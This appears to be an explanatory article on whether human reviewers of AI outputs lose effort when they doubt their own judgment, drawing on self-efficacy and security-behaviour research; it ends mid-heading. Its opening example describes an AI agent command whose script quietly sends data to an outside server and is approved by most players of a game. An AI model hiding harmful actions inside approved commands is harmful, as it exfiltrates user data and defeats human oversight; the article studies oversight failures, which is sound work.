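# Overseer self-efficacy and whether human reviewers of AI outputs give up

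## What reviewers of AI outputs do and what self-efficacy means

In human oversight of AI, people called reviewers or overseers check, label or approve what an AI system produces or proposes to do. Overseer self-efficacy is their belief that they can tell a good output from a bad one. The systems they review often work faster than they do or draw on more knowledge. Research on how people protect themselves from other dangers suggests that those who doubt they can counter a threat may stop trying. Giving up in this sense differs from tiredness and from sensible trust in a good system, though all three can lead a reviewer to click "approve".

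Suppose a software developer is working with an AI coding agent, which writes code and runs commands on the developer's machine. The agent says it will run the bundle analyzer, a routine tool that reports the file sizes of a web application. The developer sees a prompt to approve the command `npm run analyze`. This command runs whatever line the project's configuration file lists under "analyze". In this case, the line passes the tool's report to a second program, which quietly posts it to an outside server. The developer would have to read the line and understand its notation to discover this. They have other work waiting, and may recognize only the first half of the line.

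The example comes from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which draws on 409,000 decisions, players approved this command 64.7% of the time, the highest approval rate for any of the game's 37 threats. The suspicious line appeared in the agent's log just above the prompt. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, far more than a developer meets at work, so the approval rate can't be used as an estimate for real projects. The published data include players' clicks but not what they thought of their own ability, so the reasons for approval are unknown. Some players probably never looked at the log. Others may have looked, failed to follow it and concluded that they couldn't judge the command.

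### Three kinds of review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as monitoring what a system does and intervening when necessary. How much a reviewer can monitor or intervene depends on the job.

A radiologist who checks a finished output is comparatively well placed. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that analyzes head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist sees both the tool's answer and the scan, so they can judge the evidence themselves. They can correct the result before anyone treats the patient, and a senior colleague may audit the decision later.

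Other reviewers label outputs for training. The company developing a language model shows a labeler a user's request and two or more candidate answers, and the labeler marks the best one or scores each. The company then uses many such judgments to adjust the model, commonly by training a second model to predict what labelers prefer and rewarding the first for answers that the second scores highly. Often the labeler sees only the text and may lack the time or means to check a summary against a long document or test a block of code. A single label doesn't block an output, and labelers seldom learn whether their labels were right.

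The developer in the opening case does the third kind of work, approving an action before it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt for a shell command shows a short description such as "Run the test suite", the command itself, and a question about whether to proceed. Anthropic documents up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automatic mode; and no. On most prompts the developer can attach a comment, and if the developer refuses, the agent receives the comment as the reason. Answering "don't ask again" to a shell command normally saves a rule that applies in later sessions anywhere in the same code repository, so one answer can approve many future commands. In the documented example, the prompt shows the name of the test command but not the script it runs.

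Fewer people now answer such prompts one by one. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have sent each action to an automated classifier that blocks what looks destructive or out of bounds, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The agent goes back to asking the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The approvals left to people are therefore probably harder, on average, than the prompts developers used to click through.

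### Bandura's account of self-efficacy

The idea of self-efficacy comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura. In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) defined an efficacy expectation as "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior required" for an outcome. An outcome expectation, by contrast, is the estimate that a certain behavior leads to a certain result. The developer may be sure that reading the script would expose the data theft, but also sure that they cannot read it. On Bandura's account, the belief that reading it would expose the theft then doesn't motivate them to try.

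Self-efficacy is specific to particular tasks. Bandura gave people a graded list of tasks, asked which they could do and how certain they were, and then watched them try. *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (Bandura, 1982) reviews an experiment in which people with phobias mastered increasingly threatening tasks until their self-efficacy reached a preset low, medium or high level. The higher the level, the more they could do afterwards, both between groups and within the same person. Mastering tasks also builds skill, so it is hard to attribute this result to the belief alone. A further experiment therefore raised self-efficacy only by having people watch someone else cope, and performance again rose with self-efficacy. As Bandura pointed out, watching a competent person also teaches technique, so this experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the belief either.

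Bandura's most important claim for reviewers is that when difficulties arise, people with serious doubts about their abilities "slacken their efforts or give up altogether", while those with a strong sense of efficacy try harder. But he adds that some self-doubt helps while a person is still learning, because people who feel supremely capable see little need to prepare. A reviewer who is certain of catching any error may therefore make less effort to learn how the system fails.

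Bandura named four sources from which people form the belief:

- Past success is the most powerful. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, especially early ones.
- Watching others matters when the others seem similar to oneself. Seeing them succeed raises the belief, and seeing them fail despite hard effort lowers it.
- Persuasion can help if it stays within realistic bounds, though on its own it has limited power to produce a lasting change.
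- Bodily state serves as a clue. People read tension as a sign that they are about to fail, and in physical tasks they read fatigue and aches as weakness.

Reviewers get little from some of these sources. A developer who approves a hundred harmless commands has had no failures but hasn't learned whether they would have caught a harmful one. Similarly, a labeler who never sees the correct answers doesn't learn whether their labels are right. The fourth source makes it harder to separate giving up from fatigue, because a tired reviewer may take the tiredness as evidence that they can't do the task. Bandura's remarks on fatigue concern strength and stamina, so applying them to mental work is conjecture.

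Bandura also distinguished two reasons for giving up. People may doubt that they can do what the task requires, or they may be sure of their ability but expect it to make no difference because the people or institutions around them will not respond. People who feel incapable, in a setting where nobody's efforts succeed, sink into apathy, whereas capable people whose efforts go nowhere tend to protest, press for change or leave. A content reviewer who writes angry memos about ignored objections, for example, has not lost self-efficacy. People who doubt themselves need skill and a firmer belief in their ability, while people who are ignored need a different environment.

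People who doubt themselves can also use what Bandura called proxy control, handing the matter to someone with more power or skill and trying to influence that person instead. In studies by Miller and her associates, participants led to believe that they had superior coping ability dealt with a threat themselves, while those led to believe that they were less skilled readily let another person do it. Handing over control spares people work and stress, but it also deprives them of practice that might have made them capable, so they become more dependent.

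Bandura's proxies were people, so applying the idea to AI systems is an inference. It applies oddly to review work, where the most convenient proxy is the system under review. A radiologist who doubts their own reading and adopts the tool's is relying on the tool to check itself. A developer who switches to automatic mode relies on a separate classifier, which at least provides a second opinion.

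### Efficacy, confidence, trust and skill

People conflate several of these beliefs in everyday speech, and so do some studies. Spitzer and Holstein (2026) separate three of them in *Believing vs. Achieving*. Efficacy is an assessment of capability, either one's own (self-efficacy) or the system's (AI efficacy). Confidence is an estimate of the probability that one specific decision is correct. Trust is a perception of the system as reliable, together with a willingness to depend on it. Actual skill is a fourth concept and, unlike the other three, is not a belief or an attitude.

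Self-efficacy, confidence, trust, AI efficacy and skill can differ in a single case. A developer may think they are bad at reading shell scripts (low self-efficacy) yet feel certain that a particular script is malicious because it contains an unfamiliar web address (high confidence). They may also have relied happily on the agent for months (high trust) and consider it excellent at writing code (high AI efficacy). None of this establishes their skill, meaning whether they would catch most malicious scripts in a fair test.

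Self-efficacy and confidence are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Spitzer and Holstein distinguish general efficacy beliefs, which people form before a task, from judgments about a particular instance, such as "I can do this one better than the AI". A judgment about one instance is very close to confidence in one answer. General self-efficacy is steadier and more plausibly explains why someone stops trying across a whole day's work.

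Much research on people and AI, including Spitzer and Holstein's, measures whether participants believe they can do the task themselves. Overseer self-efficacy is the belief that one can judge the output. An editor may spot a bad translation without being able to produce a good one, and a programmer who writes decent code may be bad at finding flaws in someone else's. Research on people's confidence in doing a task is therefore only indirect evidence about their confidence in judging the output.

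Bandura argued in 1977 that expectation alone will not produce performance if a person lacks the underlying abilities. He later observed that many competent people feel incapable, while many less competent people are untroubled. A reviewer who gained self-efficacy but not skill would scrutinize outputs energetically and still miss errors.

Measuring a reviewer's skill requires both the share of bad outputs they reject and the share of good outputs they reject by mistake, because anyone can catch every bad output by rejecting everything. In the browser game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands.

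### Protection motivation theory

The link from self-efficacy to protective behavior has its best-known statement in protection motivation theory. The psychologist Ronald Rogers put it forward in 1975 to explain why frightening messages about health sometimes change what people do and sometimes fail. Earlier findings on fear had conflicted, and Rogers thought that researchers had not separated the parts of the message. He picked out three: how bad the event would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended response works. Each gives rise to a matching belief, and in the original theory the beliefs multiply:

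motivation = severity × vulnerability × response efficacy

Vulnerability here means how likely a person thinks the threat is to affect them. If any term is zero, motivation is zero. A smoker who thinks lung cancer is terrible and likely, but doesn't think quitting would help, has no motivation to quit.

In 1983 Rogers revised the theory to include the costs of the protective act, the rewards of not changing, and self-efficacy, which studies had by then strongly linked to changes in behavior. The revised theory describes two appraisals. In threat appraisal, a person weighs severity and vulnerability against the rewards of not changing. In coping appraisal, they weigh response efficacy and self-efficacy against response cost. They may then respond adaptively, which reduces the danger, or maladaptively, for example by denying the danger, avoiding the thought of it or carrying on as before.

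Many later studies use a shorter version with five beliefs and estimate a separate weight for each. Carried over to the developer at the prompt, the five become these questions:

| Belief | The developer's question |
|---|---|
| Severity | How much damage would a malicious command do here? |
| Vulnerability | How likely is it that this command is malicious? |
| Response efficacy | Would checking and refusing prevent the damage? |
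| Self-efficacy | Can I tell from the script whether it is malicious? |
| Response cost | How much time and interruption would checking take? |

Scrutiny is then the adaptive response, and approving outputs unread is the maladaptive one. The fit is imperfect because Rogers had in mind people protecting themselves, whereas a radiologist's error harms the patient and a labeler's error harms later users of the model. The threat may therefore matter less to the person who has to act.

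The theory predicts that reviewers will scrutinize outputs less as their self-efficacy falls, other things being equal. The stronger idea that a reviewer without self-efficacy will give up altogether comes from Bandura, and follows from neither version of the theory. The 1975 formula has the all-or-nothing property but doesn't include self-efficacy. The revised theory does include it, but when researchers add up separately weighted beliefs, a strong enough sense of danger can make up for self-doubt.

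### What an observer could measure

An approval looks the same in the records whatever lay behind it, so the terms for poor review need definitions that someone could check.

Deference means adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own judgment. An experimenter can measure it by collecting the reviewer's answer before showing the AI's, then counting how often the reviewer switches when the two differ. This count does not measure whether deferring was wise. A reviewer who defers to a system that is usually right will make fewer mistakes than one who does not.

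Disengagement is a reduction in effort or attention, so an observer looks for it by comparing the time a reviewer spends per item, the files they open and the comments they write with their own earlier record. Speed alone is a weak sign, because experts also get faster as they learn where to look.

Rubber-stamping means approving an output without any check that could have changed the verdict. A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits, and takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may well be right, but if one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

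A seeded error, a known mistake placed among the real items, gives firmer evidence. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, and the testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects. Still, the rarity of real threats cannot explain the result, because every session contained a dangerous command. A seeded error does not show why a reviewer missed it. To link misses to self-efficacy, a researcher has to ask reviewers how capable they think they are before the test, then check whether their answers predict who misses the error.

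### Where self-efficacy fits among the conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer needs more than belief in their own ability. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. First, the person needs causal power, meaning that they can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work gives them no such power. Second, they need epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help. Third, they need self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. A job too dull for anyone to concentrate on can destroy this ability. Fourth, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce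 the risk and are willing to make the effort.

Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes a person more likely to meet the conditions, not as a condition itself. They do not discuss self-efficacy as a condition either, but their treatment of motivation suggests where it belongs. They hold that motivation supports fitting intentions, self-control and persistence in staying informed, and they do not connect it with causal power. If Bandura is right that self-doubt reduces effort, self-efficacy should affect the same three conditions. The most direct effect would be on self-control and the willingness to make an effort. Epistemic access would be affected indirectly, because a developer who expects not to understand the script will not open the file and so never gains the knowledge they lacked.

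Self-efficacy cannot change a reviewer's causal power, because confidence does not repair a broken stop button. A reviewer's belief about their causal power is distinct from the power itself and corresponds to response efficacy in Rogers's theory.

The conditions also help to sort cases of low self-efficacy. A developer who sees only `npm run analyze` and thinks "I can't tell whether this is safe" is correct, and encouragement would make that belief less accurate. This developer lacks epistemic access and needs to see the script. Low self-efficacy is the obstacle when the developer can already see the script and could follow it with a minute's work, but approves the command because they assume they couldn't.

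## What security research found about self-efficacy and protective behavior

Security researchers have studied for about twenty years whether people who doubt themselves skip precautions. Their subjects were choosing passwords, installing software or deciding whether to trust an email, not reviewing AI output, so the findings apply to reviewers only by analogy. There are enough of these studies to pool the results and see which parts of protection motivation theory the evidence supports.

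### How the theory came to computer security

Rogers developed the theory for health, but by 1983 he thought it applied to "any situation involving threat". Like health warnings, security warnings describe a danger and recommend a precaution that many people find tedious. Haag, Siponen and Liu (2021), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research*, found 67 papers from 2005 to 2017 that applied the theory to security threats.

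*Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security Context* (Mayer, Kunz and Volkamer, 2017) gives everyday examples of these beliefs. A user may doubt that they can install security updates on their own, or that checking links in emails prevents phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving away passwords or money. Another example is that typing a password takes time.

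Much of the research concerns employees, because companies want to know why staff break rules about passwords, personal devices and confidential files. An employee's mistake, like a reviewer's, often harms mainly other people.

The typical study is a questionnaire. Of the 67 papers, 76.1% used a single survey, and only 13.4% used laboratory or field experiments. In *Knowing Better, Doing Better* (2025), for example, Bluhm, Watson and colleagues had 222 people rate statements from "totally disagree" to "totally agree". The statements included "I feel comfortable using protection tools against cybercrime" for self-efficacy and "I am likely to use protection tools against cybercrime" for intention. They then calculated how well each belief predicted intention. The standardized coefficient was 0.42 for self-efficacy, 0.28 for severity, 0.18 for vulnerability and 0.13 for response efficacy. A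 coefficient of 0.42 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on self-efficacy scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on intention, if their other beliefs were the same.

This method can make the link look stronger than it is. The same person answers both questions within minutes, and the two statements are worded almost alike, so anyone who likes security software will tend to agree with both. A single survey also can't show whether people use the tools because they feel capable or feel capable because they already use the tools, and the answer may differ from person to person.

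### Pooled results for each belief

Mou, Cohen and colleagues (2022) pooled 92 studies in *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* and found that self-efficacy and response efficacy had the largest average effects on security behavior. Mayer and colleagues instead looked for beliefs whose effects on intention stayed above a threshold across studies, counting a standardized coefficient as small from 0.1 and medium from 0.3.

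| Belief | Mou and colleagues: support across 92 studies | Mayer and colleagues: size of reliable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | Yes, among the two largest effects | Small |
| Response efficacy | Yes, among the two largest effects | Small |
| Severity | Yes | Small |
| Vulnerability | Mixed | None |
| Response cost | No | Small |

The figures in the last column are probably inflated, because Mayer and colleagues counted only statistically significant results. Leaving out null results makes a weak effect look more consistent. This may explain why response cost appears in their list but failed in the larger analysis.

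*Examining the differential effectiveness of fear appeals in information security management* (2023), a meta-analysis of 341 articles, also found that efficacy predicts the motivation to protect oneself better than threat does. It found response cost ineffective "as currently measured", but cost may matter later, when a person who means to act finds out how much trouble it is. Zou, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, cite two earlier studies that point this way. In one, time and inconvenience deterred employees from fully following rules on personal devices. In the other, good intentions led to less secure behavior among users who wanted to minimize effort. The surveys therefore don't rule out an effect of a reviewer's workload.

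The setting makes some difference too. *A Meta-Analysis of Studies on Protection Motivation Theory and Information Security Behaviour* (Sommestad, Karlzén and Hallberg, 2015) compared correlations across 28 surveys. On average, they were 0.03 higher for voluntary than for mandatory behavior, and 0.05 higher for specific than for general behavior. For the threat beliefs, they were 0.08 higher when the danger was to the person answering. These differences are small, but two of them count against applying the theory to reviewers, who check outputs because it is their job and mostly protect other people. Mou and colleagues likewise found the theory's links generally stronger in personal settings than at work. They also found that intentions and behavior matched most closely at work and where people had rules to follow, perhaps because employers can require the behavior.

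### From intentions to behavior

People do much less than they intend. Zou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behavior. In their own 2022 experiment, they told 1,386 people about a real data breach that had exposed one of their passwords and recommended changing it. Of these, 62.6% said they intended to change it. In a follow-up survey of 1,175 participants, 27.2% said they had, though this figure relies on self-reports.

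Some participants failed to act for reasons other than giving up. The average breach was about five years old, and half the participants rated the affected account "very unimportant". Ignoring a warning about an account like that, such as a forgotten gaming account, may be sensible. Some participants could not find an account to change, and others asked for a reset email that never came.

Self-reports are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Does protection motivation predict self-protective online behaviour?*, van ’t Hoff-de Goede, Leukfeldt and colleagues (2025) hid tests of behavior in a questionnaire, including one of whether participants would download potentially harmful software. The beliefs described by protection motivation theory predicted what people said they did online, but predicted what they actually did less consistently. The results for actual behavior matter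 more for reviewers of AI outputs, because oversight depends on whether they catch errors, not just whether they intend to.

Experiments that record behavior are rarer, but they suggest that telling people what to do works better than frightening them. In *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges*, van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues tested two kinds of notification on 2,024 internet users in five European countries. A coping message explained how to reduce the risk, and a threat message described what could go wrong. Both led to more secure behavior, but the coping message had the larger effect, and adding the threat message to it did not increase that effect. In *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages*, van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego watched 5,065 people from the same countries buy something in a mock online store. Telling these participants what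 steps to take also made their behavior safer.

These results may not be due to self-efficacy, because a message with instructions also gives people knowledge, which they might act on without feeling any more capable. Simon, Watson and van Sintemaartensdijk (2025), in *Response-efficacy messages produce stronger passwords than self-efficacy messages … for now*, came closer to testing self-efficacy separately. They had 221 people create passwords for three fictional accounts after reading a message about self-efficacy, response efficacy or both. Those who read the self-efficacy messages created passwords with lower entropy, meaning they were easier to guess. Only the combined message raised people's intention to use strong passwords, and after four weeks neither type of message had a clear effect on what they did. Perhaps the encouragement made the task seem easy, so people took less care.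 The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, but it would fit Bandura's remark that people who feel supremely capable see little need to prepare.

### Fear without efficacy

A warning can frighten people but leave them feeling helpless. The psychologist Howard Leventhal proposed in 1970 that people respond to a threat in two ways. In danger control, they try to solve the problem. In fear control, they try to reduce their fear, for instance by denying the danger or refusing to think about it. Leventhal did not specify when one response would be stronger than the other, which the communication researcher Kim Witte tried to do in 1992 with the extended parallel process model.

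In Witte's model, a person first judges how serious a threat is and then whether they can do anything effective about it. If efficacy outweighs the threat, they turn to danger control. Past the critical point, where the threat begins to outweigh efficacy, they turn to fear control. Xie, Siponen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Dominant Mediator in EPPM*, illustrate this with someone who reads about ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer until the owner pays. If the reader trusts their anti-malware program, they may start scanning every download. If they doubt that it works, they may ignore its notifications and tell themselves that ransomware happens to other people.

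Witte later gave a formula for deciding which response dominates:

discriminant value = z(perceived efficacy) − z(perceived threat)

Here z is how many standard deviations a person's score is above or below the average. Someone half a standard deviation below average on efficacy and one above average on threat gets −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which puts them in fear control because it is negative. The scores are relative to the other participants, so in a group of security experts, a capable person could get a negative value just by being less confident than their colleagues. Xie and colleagues add that the formula leaves out other influences, such as how long someone has used the software.

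Rogers arrived at a similar prediction. As Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues (2024), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research*, explain, he gave up the multiplication in his 1975 formula when the evidence failed to support it. He then held that beliefs add up within each appraisal, while the threat and coping appraisals interact. One simple way to write such an interaction is:

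motivation = a × threat + b × coping + c × (threat × coping)

Both appraisals are measured from the average, so below-average coping is negative. One more unit of threat changes motivation by a + c × coping. If a is 0.1 and c is 0.2, that extra unit raises motivation by 0.3 for a person one unit above average on coping and lowers it by 0.1 for a person one unit below. Haag and colleagues call this reversal the boomerang effect and attribute it to helplessness, saying that people who cannot carry out the precaution cling to the maladaptive response to regain a sense of control. An analysis that weights threat and coping separately, without a term for their product, can't detect the reversal.

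The experiment on breached passwords partly tests this, because some participants read only a threat message, some only coping instructions, some both, and some neither.

| Message | Intended to change the password | Reported changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| Threat only | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| Coping only | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| Both | 62.3% | 31.1% |

The threat message did not backfire. People who read it alone were the most likely to intend a change, and those who read both messages were the most likely to report making one. But the differences among the four groups were not significant overall, nor were those among the three groups that read a message. The coping instructions did not raise self-efficacy, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when that belief changes. The task was also familiar. A fairer test of Witte's model would frighten people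 about something they doubt they can handle.

Other evidence is suggestive. The meta-analysis of 341 articles supports models that treat danger control and fear control separately. Among household users of anti-malware software, Xie and colleagues found that perceived efficacy mattered significantly more than fear in explaining the intention to keep actively using it. But these users were experienced, so they had less reason than most to feel helpless. *Exploring Motivations for Online Privacy Protection Behavior* surveyed a panel of 928 people who saw data collection as a severe threat to them personally. They had mixed confidence in the available protections and protected their privacy only rarely or occasionally. Either fear control or inconvenience could explain this pattern.

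It is also unclear how much fear security warnings cause. Haag and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which security threat messages evoked no fear. They point out that some questionnaires measure "fear" with statements such as "My computer might become unusable due to malware", which a calm person could agree with. If a warning about one's own computer isn't frightening, a routine approval prompt is even less likely to be. Reviewers who avoid a hard check may be trying to escape boredom or embarrassment, feelings that Witte's model doesn't cover.

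### Security fatigue

Interviews show what giving up is like better than questionnaires do. In *Security Fatigue* (2016), Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analyzed interviews with 40 ordinary computer users. The interviewers asked about online security and privacy in general, not about fatigue, but most participants brought it up. They said they were tired of constant warnings, remembering passwords and having to stay alert. Some had stopped paying attention to warnings, and others put off decisions or took the easiest option.

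The interviews suggest several reasons besides tiredness. Some participants thought nobody would bother to attack them, which is low perceived vulnerability. Others regarded security as a job for their bank or for someone with more expertise, which resembles Bandura's proxy control. Others asked how they could protect their data when large companies kept losing theirs. This is doubt about response efficacy, which a person could have even if they were able to choose a strong password. "Fatigue" is therefore an imprecise name for what the interviews found, and rest would relieve only part of it.

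The forty interviews show that the same person can feel both resigned and weary, which makes it hard for researchers to tell the two apart from clicks alone. The interviews cannot establish how common these feelings are or whether they cause risky behavior.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Unjustified self-efficacy can be a danger, as can low self-efficacy. Bluhm and colleagues asked participants how well informed they felt about cybercrime, then gave them a nine-question test on matters such as firewalls, backups and software updates. Participants got 4.74 answers right on average, and only 21.4% answered the question on password strength correctly. The correlation between how informed they felt and how well they scored was just 0.21.

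Feeling informed strongly predicted self-efficacy, with a coefficient of 0.43. Actual knowledge did not significantly predict self-efficacy once the researchers controlled for felt knowledge, but it did predict response efficacy, the belief that protective tools work. People who knew more trusted the internet less, whereas people who felt more informed trusted it more.

Self-efficacy and actual knowledge still each predicted the intention to use protective tools, independently of the other. The sample was small and came partly from a university's participant pool, and the knowledge test had low internal consistency, meaning that people who got one question right often missed others. Even so, the findings are a reason to test reviewers' skill rather than only ask them about it.

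Studies disagree about whether feeling informed makes people more or less likely to protect themselves. De Kimpe, Walrave and colleagues (2021), in *What We Think We Know About Cybersecurity*, surveyed a representative sample of 967 people. Those who felt well informed considered cybercrime a more serious problem but felt less vulnerable to it, and they were less inclined to take precautions. Bluhm and colleagues expected the same result but found that people who felt informed had stronger intentions to protect themselves. Feeling informed may make a precaution seem both manageable and unnecessary, and which effect is stronger may depend on the people and the precaution.

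Real knowledge does not guarantee safe behavior either. In a Dutch study that measured online behavior directly, more knowledgeable people were more likely to say they behaved safely. But they used weak passwords and downloaded unsafe software more often than others did, according to NSCR's *Our online behaviour is much more unsafe than we think*. Perhaps they felt able to handle the consequences, or thought little was at stake.

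Prior knowledge also seems to affect how people respond to advice. Shillair and colleagues (2015) studied protection against spyware and Trojans. As Bluhm and colleagues summarize the results, people who knew little could disregard protection when given too much information, while people who knew more were more likely to act safely. However, participants rated their own knowledge, so the "knowledgeable" group may have included people who were only confident, and the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of self-efficacy.

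Detecting phishing is the closest parallel to reviewing, because both require people to tell good items from bad ones. In *Overconfidence in Phishing Email Detection* (2016), Jingguo Wang, Yuan Li and Raghav Rao had 600 people judge a mix of phishing and genuine business emails. Participants' confidence poorly predicted their accuracy, and those who put more effort into judging were less overconfident. Bluhm and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues suggesting that high self-efficacy might make people more likely to fall for phishing. One possible reason is that people who have spotted a few clumsy attempts assume they will spot the clever ones. The same could happen to a reviewer who catches obvious mistakes in an AI's output every day.

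### Objections to how the field has used the theory

Haag and colleagues object that security researchers have tested only a narrow part of Rogers's theory and relied too much on single surveys, which can't show whether a person's behavior changes when their beliefs do. None of the 67 papers tested the whole model. Only 6.0% looked at maladaptive coping such as denial or avoidance, so researchers know much more about why people intend to act than about what they do when they give up.

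They also question two of the theory's assumptions. The first is that people feel some minimum level of concern before they consider how to cope. Many employees don't worry about security threats at all, so their self-efficacy may never affect what they do. The second is that people can tell whether a precaution works. Successful attacks often go unnoticed, so users may see no difference between protecting themselves and doing nothing. Reviewers have the same problem when nobody tells them which of their approvals were mistakes.

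On another point, Siponen and colleagues defend the field against an influential set of rules for applying the theory, published in 2015 by Boss, Galletta and colleagues. Boss and colleagues said researchers should use the full model, manipulate fear with messages, measure fear, and study behavior as well as intentions. Siponen and colleagues reply that Rogers himself often tested only parts of the model and rejected the idea that threats affect behavior through fear. They add that Boss and colleagues criticize security researchers for testing only parts of the theory, yet cite as strong support for it a meta-analysis of health studies, most of which did the same.

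Siponen and colleagues have the better case about how to read Rogers, and isolating one belief is a reasonable way to study it. But their argument doesn't establish how large a part fear plays in practice. The meta-analysis of 341 articles gives fear a central role, although that conclusion depends on how well the questionnaires measured it. Rogers thought intentions were the best measure of protection motivation, so a researcher testing his theory may measure only those, but someone who depends on a reviewer to catch errors also needs to know what the reviewer actually does.

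### Which findings carry over to reviewers

The best-supported finding is that people are more inclined to take a precaution when they feel capable of it and believe it works. Researchers have found this in many samples and for many precautions, so it probably holds for reviewers too. The effect on reviewers' behavior is likely to be modest, because much of the effect on intentions doesn't carry over to behavior. A team that raised its reviewers' self-efficacy and changed nothing else would probably see at most a small improvement in scrutiny.

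Alarming reviewers about AI errors also seems likely to achieve less than showing them how to find one. The evidence comes mostly from single decisions, such as how to act during one online purchase, whereas a reviewer may check hundreds of outputs a week. Haag and colleagues note that, in health research, threat messages have the least effect on repeated behaviors, and that specific instructions about how, when and where to act help people keep up those behaviors.

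Checking an AI output is also a different kind of precaution from choosing a strong password. A strong password helps prevent harm and makes the user safer at once. Checking detects problems, as medical screening does, so it can bring bad news, and the danger remains until someone acts on it. Haag and colleagues report that detection can increase people's fear, whereas prevention tends to reduce it. A developer who reads a suspicious script may find a problem that takes an afternoon to fix, and could have avoided that worry by approving the script unread. Reviewers' self-efficacy would therefore have to include the belief that they can deal with what they find.

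## How a reviewer decides whether checking is worthwhile

Reviewers may approve AI outputs without reading them because they doubt their own judgment, but also because they trust the AI, are short of time or expect a manager to overrule them. Protection motivation theory covers all of these reasons, which makes it useful for comparing them. Its application to review is still a hypothesis, because few studies have tested the theory on people who check AI outputs.

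### The theory applied to review

| Part of the theory | Counterpart in review | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Chance that the output contains a serious error | p |
| Severity | Loss avoided by catching the error | L |
| Self-efficacy | Reviewer's believed chance of catching the error if they check | s |
| Response efficacy | Believed chance that someone acts on an objection | r |
| Response cost | Time and trouble of checking | c |

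The revised theory also includes the rewards of not protecting oneself. For a reviewer, the main reward is the time saved by not checking, so c covers both.

The closest test of this mapping is Du (2026), *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention*, which surveyed 432 students about verifying AI-generated content before using it in their studies. One of the statements they rated, "I have the ability to judge whether AIGC is reliable", is almost a definition of overseer self-efficacy. Every belief predicted motivation in the expected direction, and none was much stronger than the others. The standardized coefficients were 0.24 for response efficacy, 0.22 for self-efficacy, 0.19 for severity, 0.17 for vulnerability and −0.18 for cost. Like most of the security surveys, this one measured intentions only once, and the students were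 protecting their own work.

Du also looked for combinations of beliefs that went with a strong intention to verify, and found three. In one of them, self-efficacy could be high or low. This is some evidence against the idea that nobody checks without self-efficacy, although "low" here means low compared with the other students.

### A simple model of checking

Suppose for now that someone always acts on an objection (r = 1). Checking an output then pays when

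p × s × L > c

Few reviewers would do this arithmetic, but it shows what their beliefs imply. Suppose one output in twenty contains a serious error (p = 0.05), catching it saves 400 minutes of later repairs, and a check takes 5 minutes. Let s be the reviewer's estimate of their chance of catching a serious error when they check. Checking is worthwhile if 0.05 × s × 400 is greater than 5, so s must be above 0.25.

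If a check takes 5 minutes, a reviewer who believes they would catch 60% of errors will check, because they expect each check to save 12 minutes on average. A reviewer who believes they would catch 20% expects to save only 4 minutes, so they don't check. If this second reviewer would in fact catch 60%, they never find out because they never check, and they lose a net 7 minutes per item, or more than 23 hours over 200 items.

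However, if the second reviewer really would catch only 20%, they are right not to check, because they would spend 5 minutes to save 4. Convincing them that they could catch 60% would lead them to waste time checking. In this model, the loss comes from a gap between belief and skill, so low self-efficacy does no harm when it is accurate.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops a fuller model with the same core. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and not check. Workers who are poor at detecting errors may rationally skip checking, without any bias. Behavior also changes abruptly at a threshold. In the simple example, a reviewer with s = 0.24 never checks and one with s = 0.26 always does, but raising s from 0.3 to 0.9 has no effect on checking. A study of reviewers all well above the threshold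 would therefore find no link between self-efficacy and checking, even if the model were correct.

Huang and colleagues consider workers who misjudge the AI's accuracy, but not workers who misjudge their own ability to detect errors. Their model therefore explains why weak checkers skip checks, but not why capable ones would.

They also show how hard it is to measure a reviewer's true s. They estimate that one clinician, who diagnosed 38 patient cases with and without an AI, detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. The clinician matched the experts on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with the AI's output, while the AI alone matched them on 14. The estimate thus depends on a difference of one case. An employer would need far more data to tell whether a reviewer's self-doubt was justified.

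### When deference is reasonable

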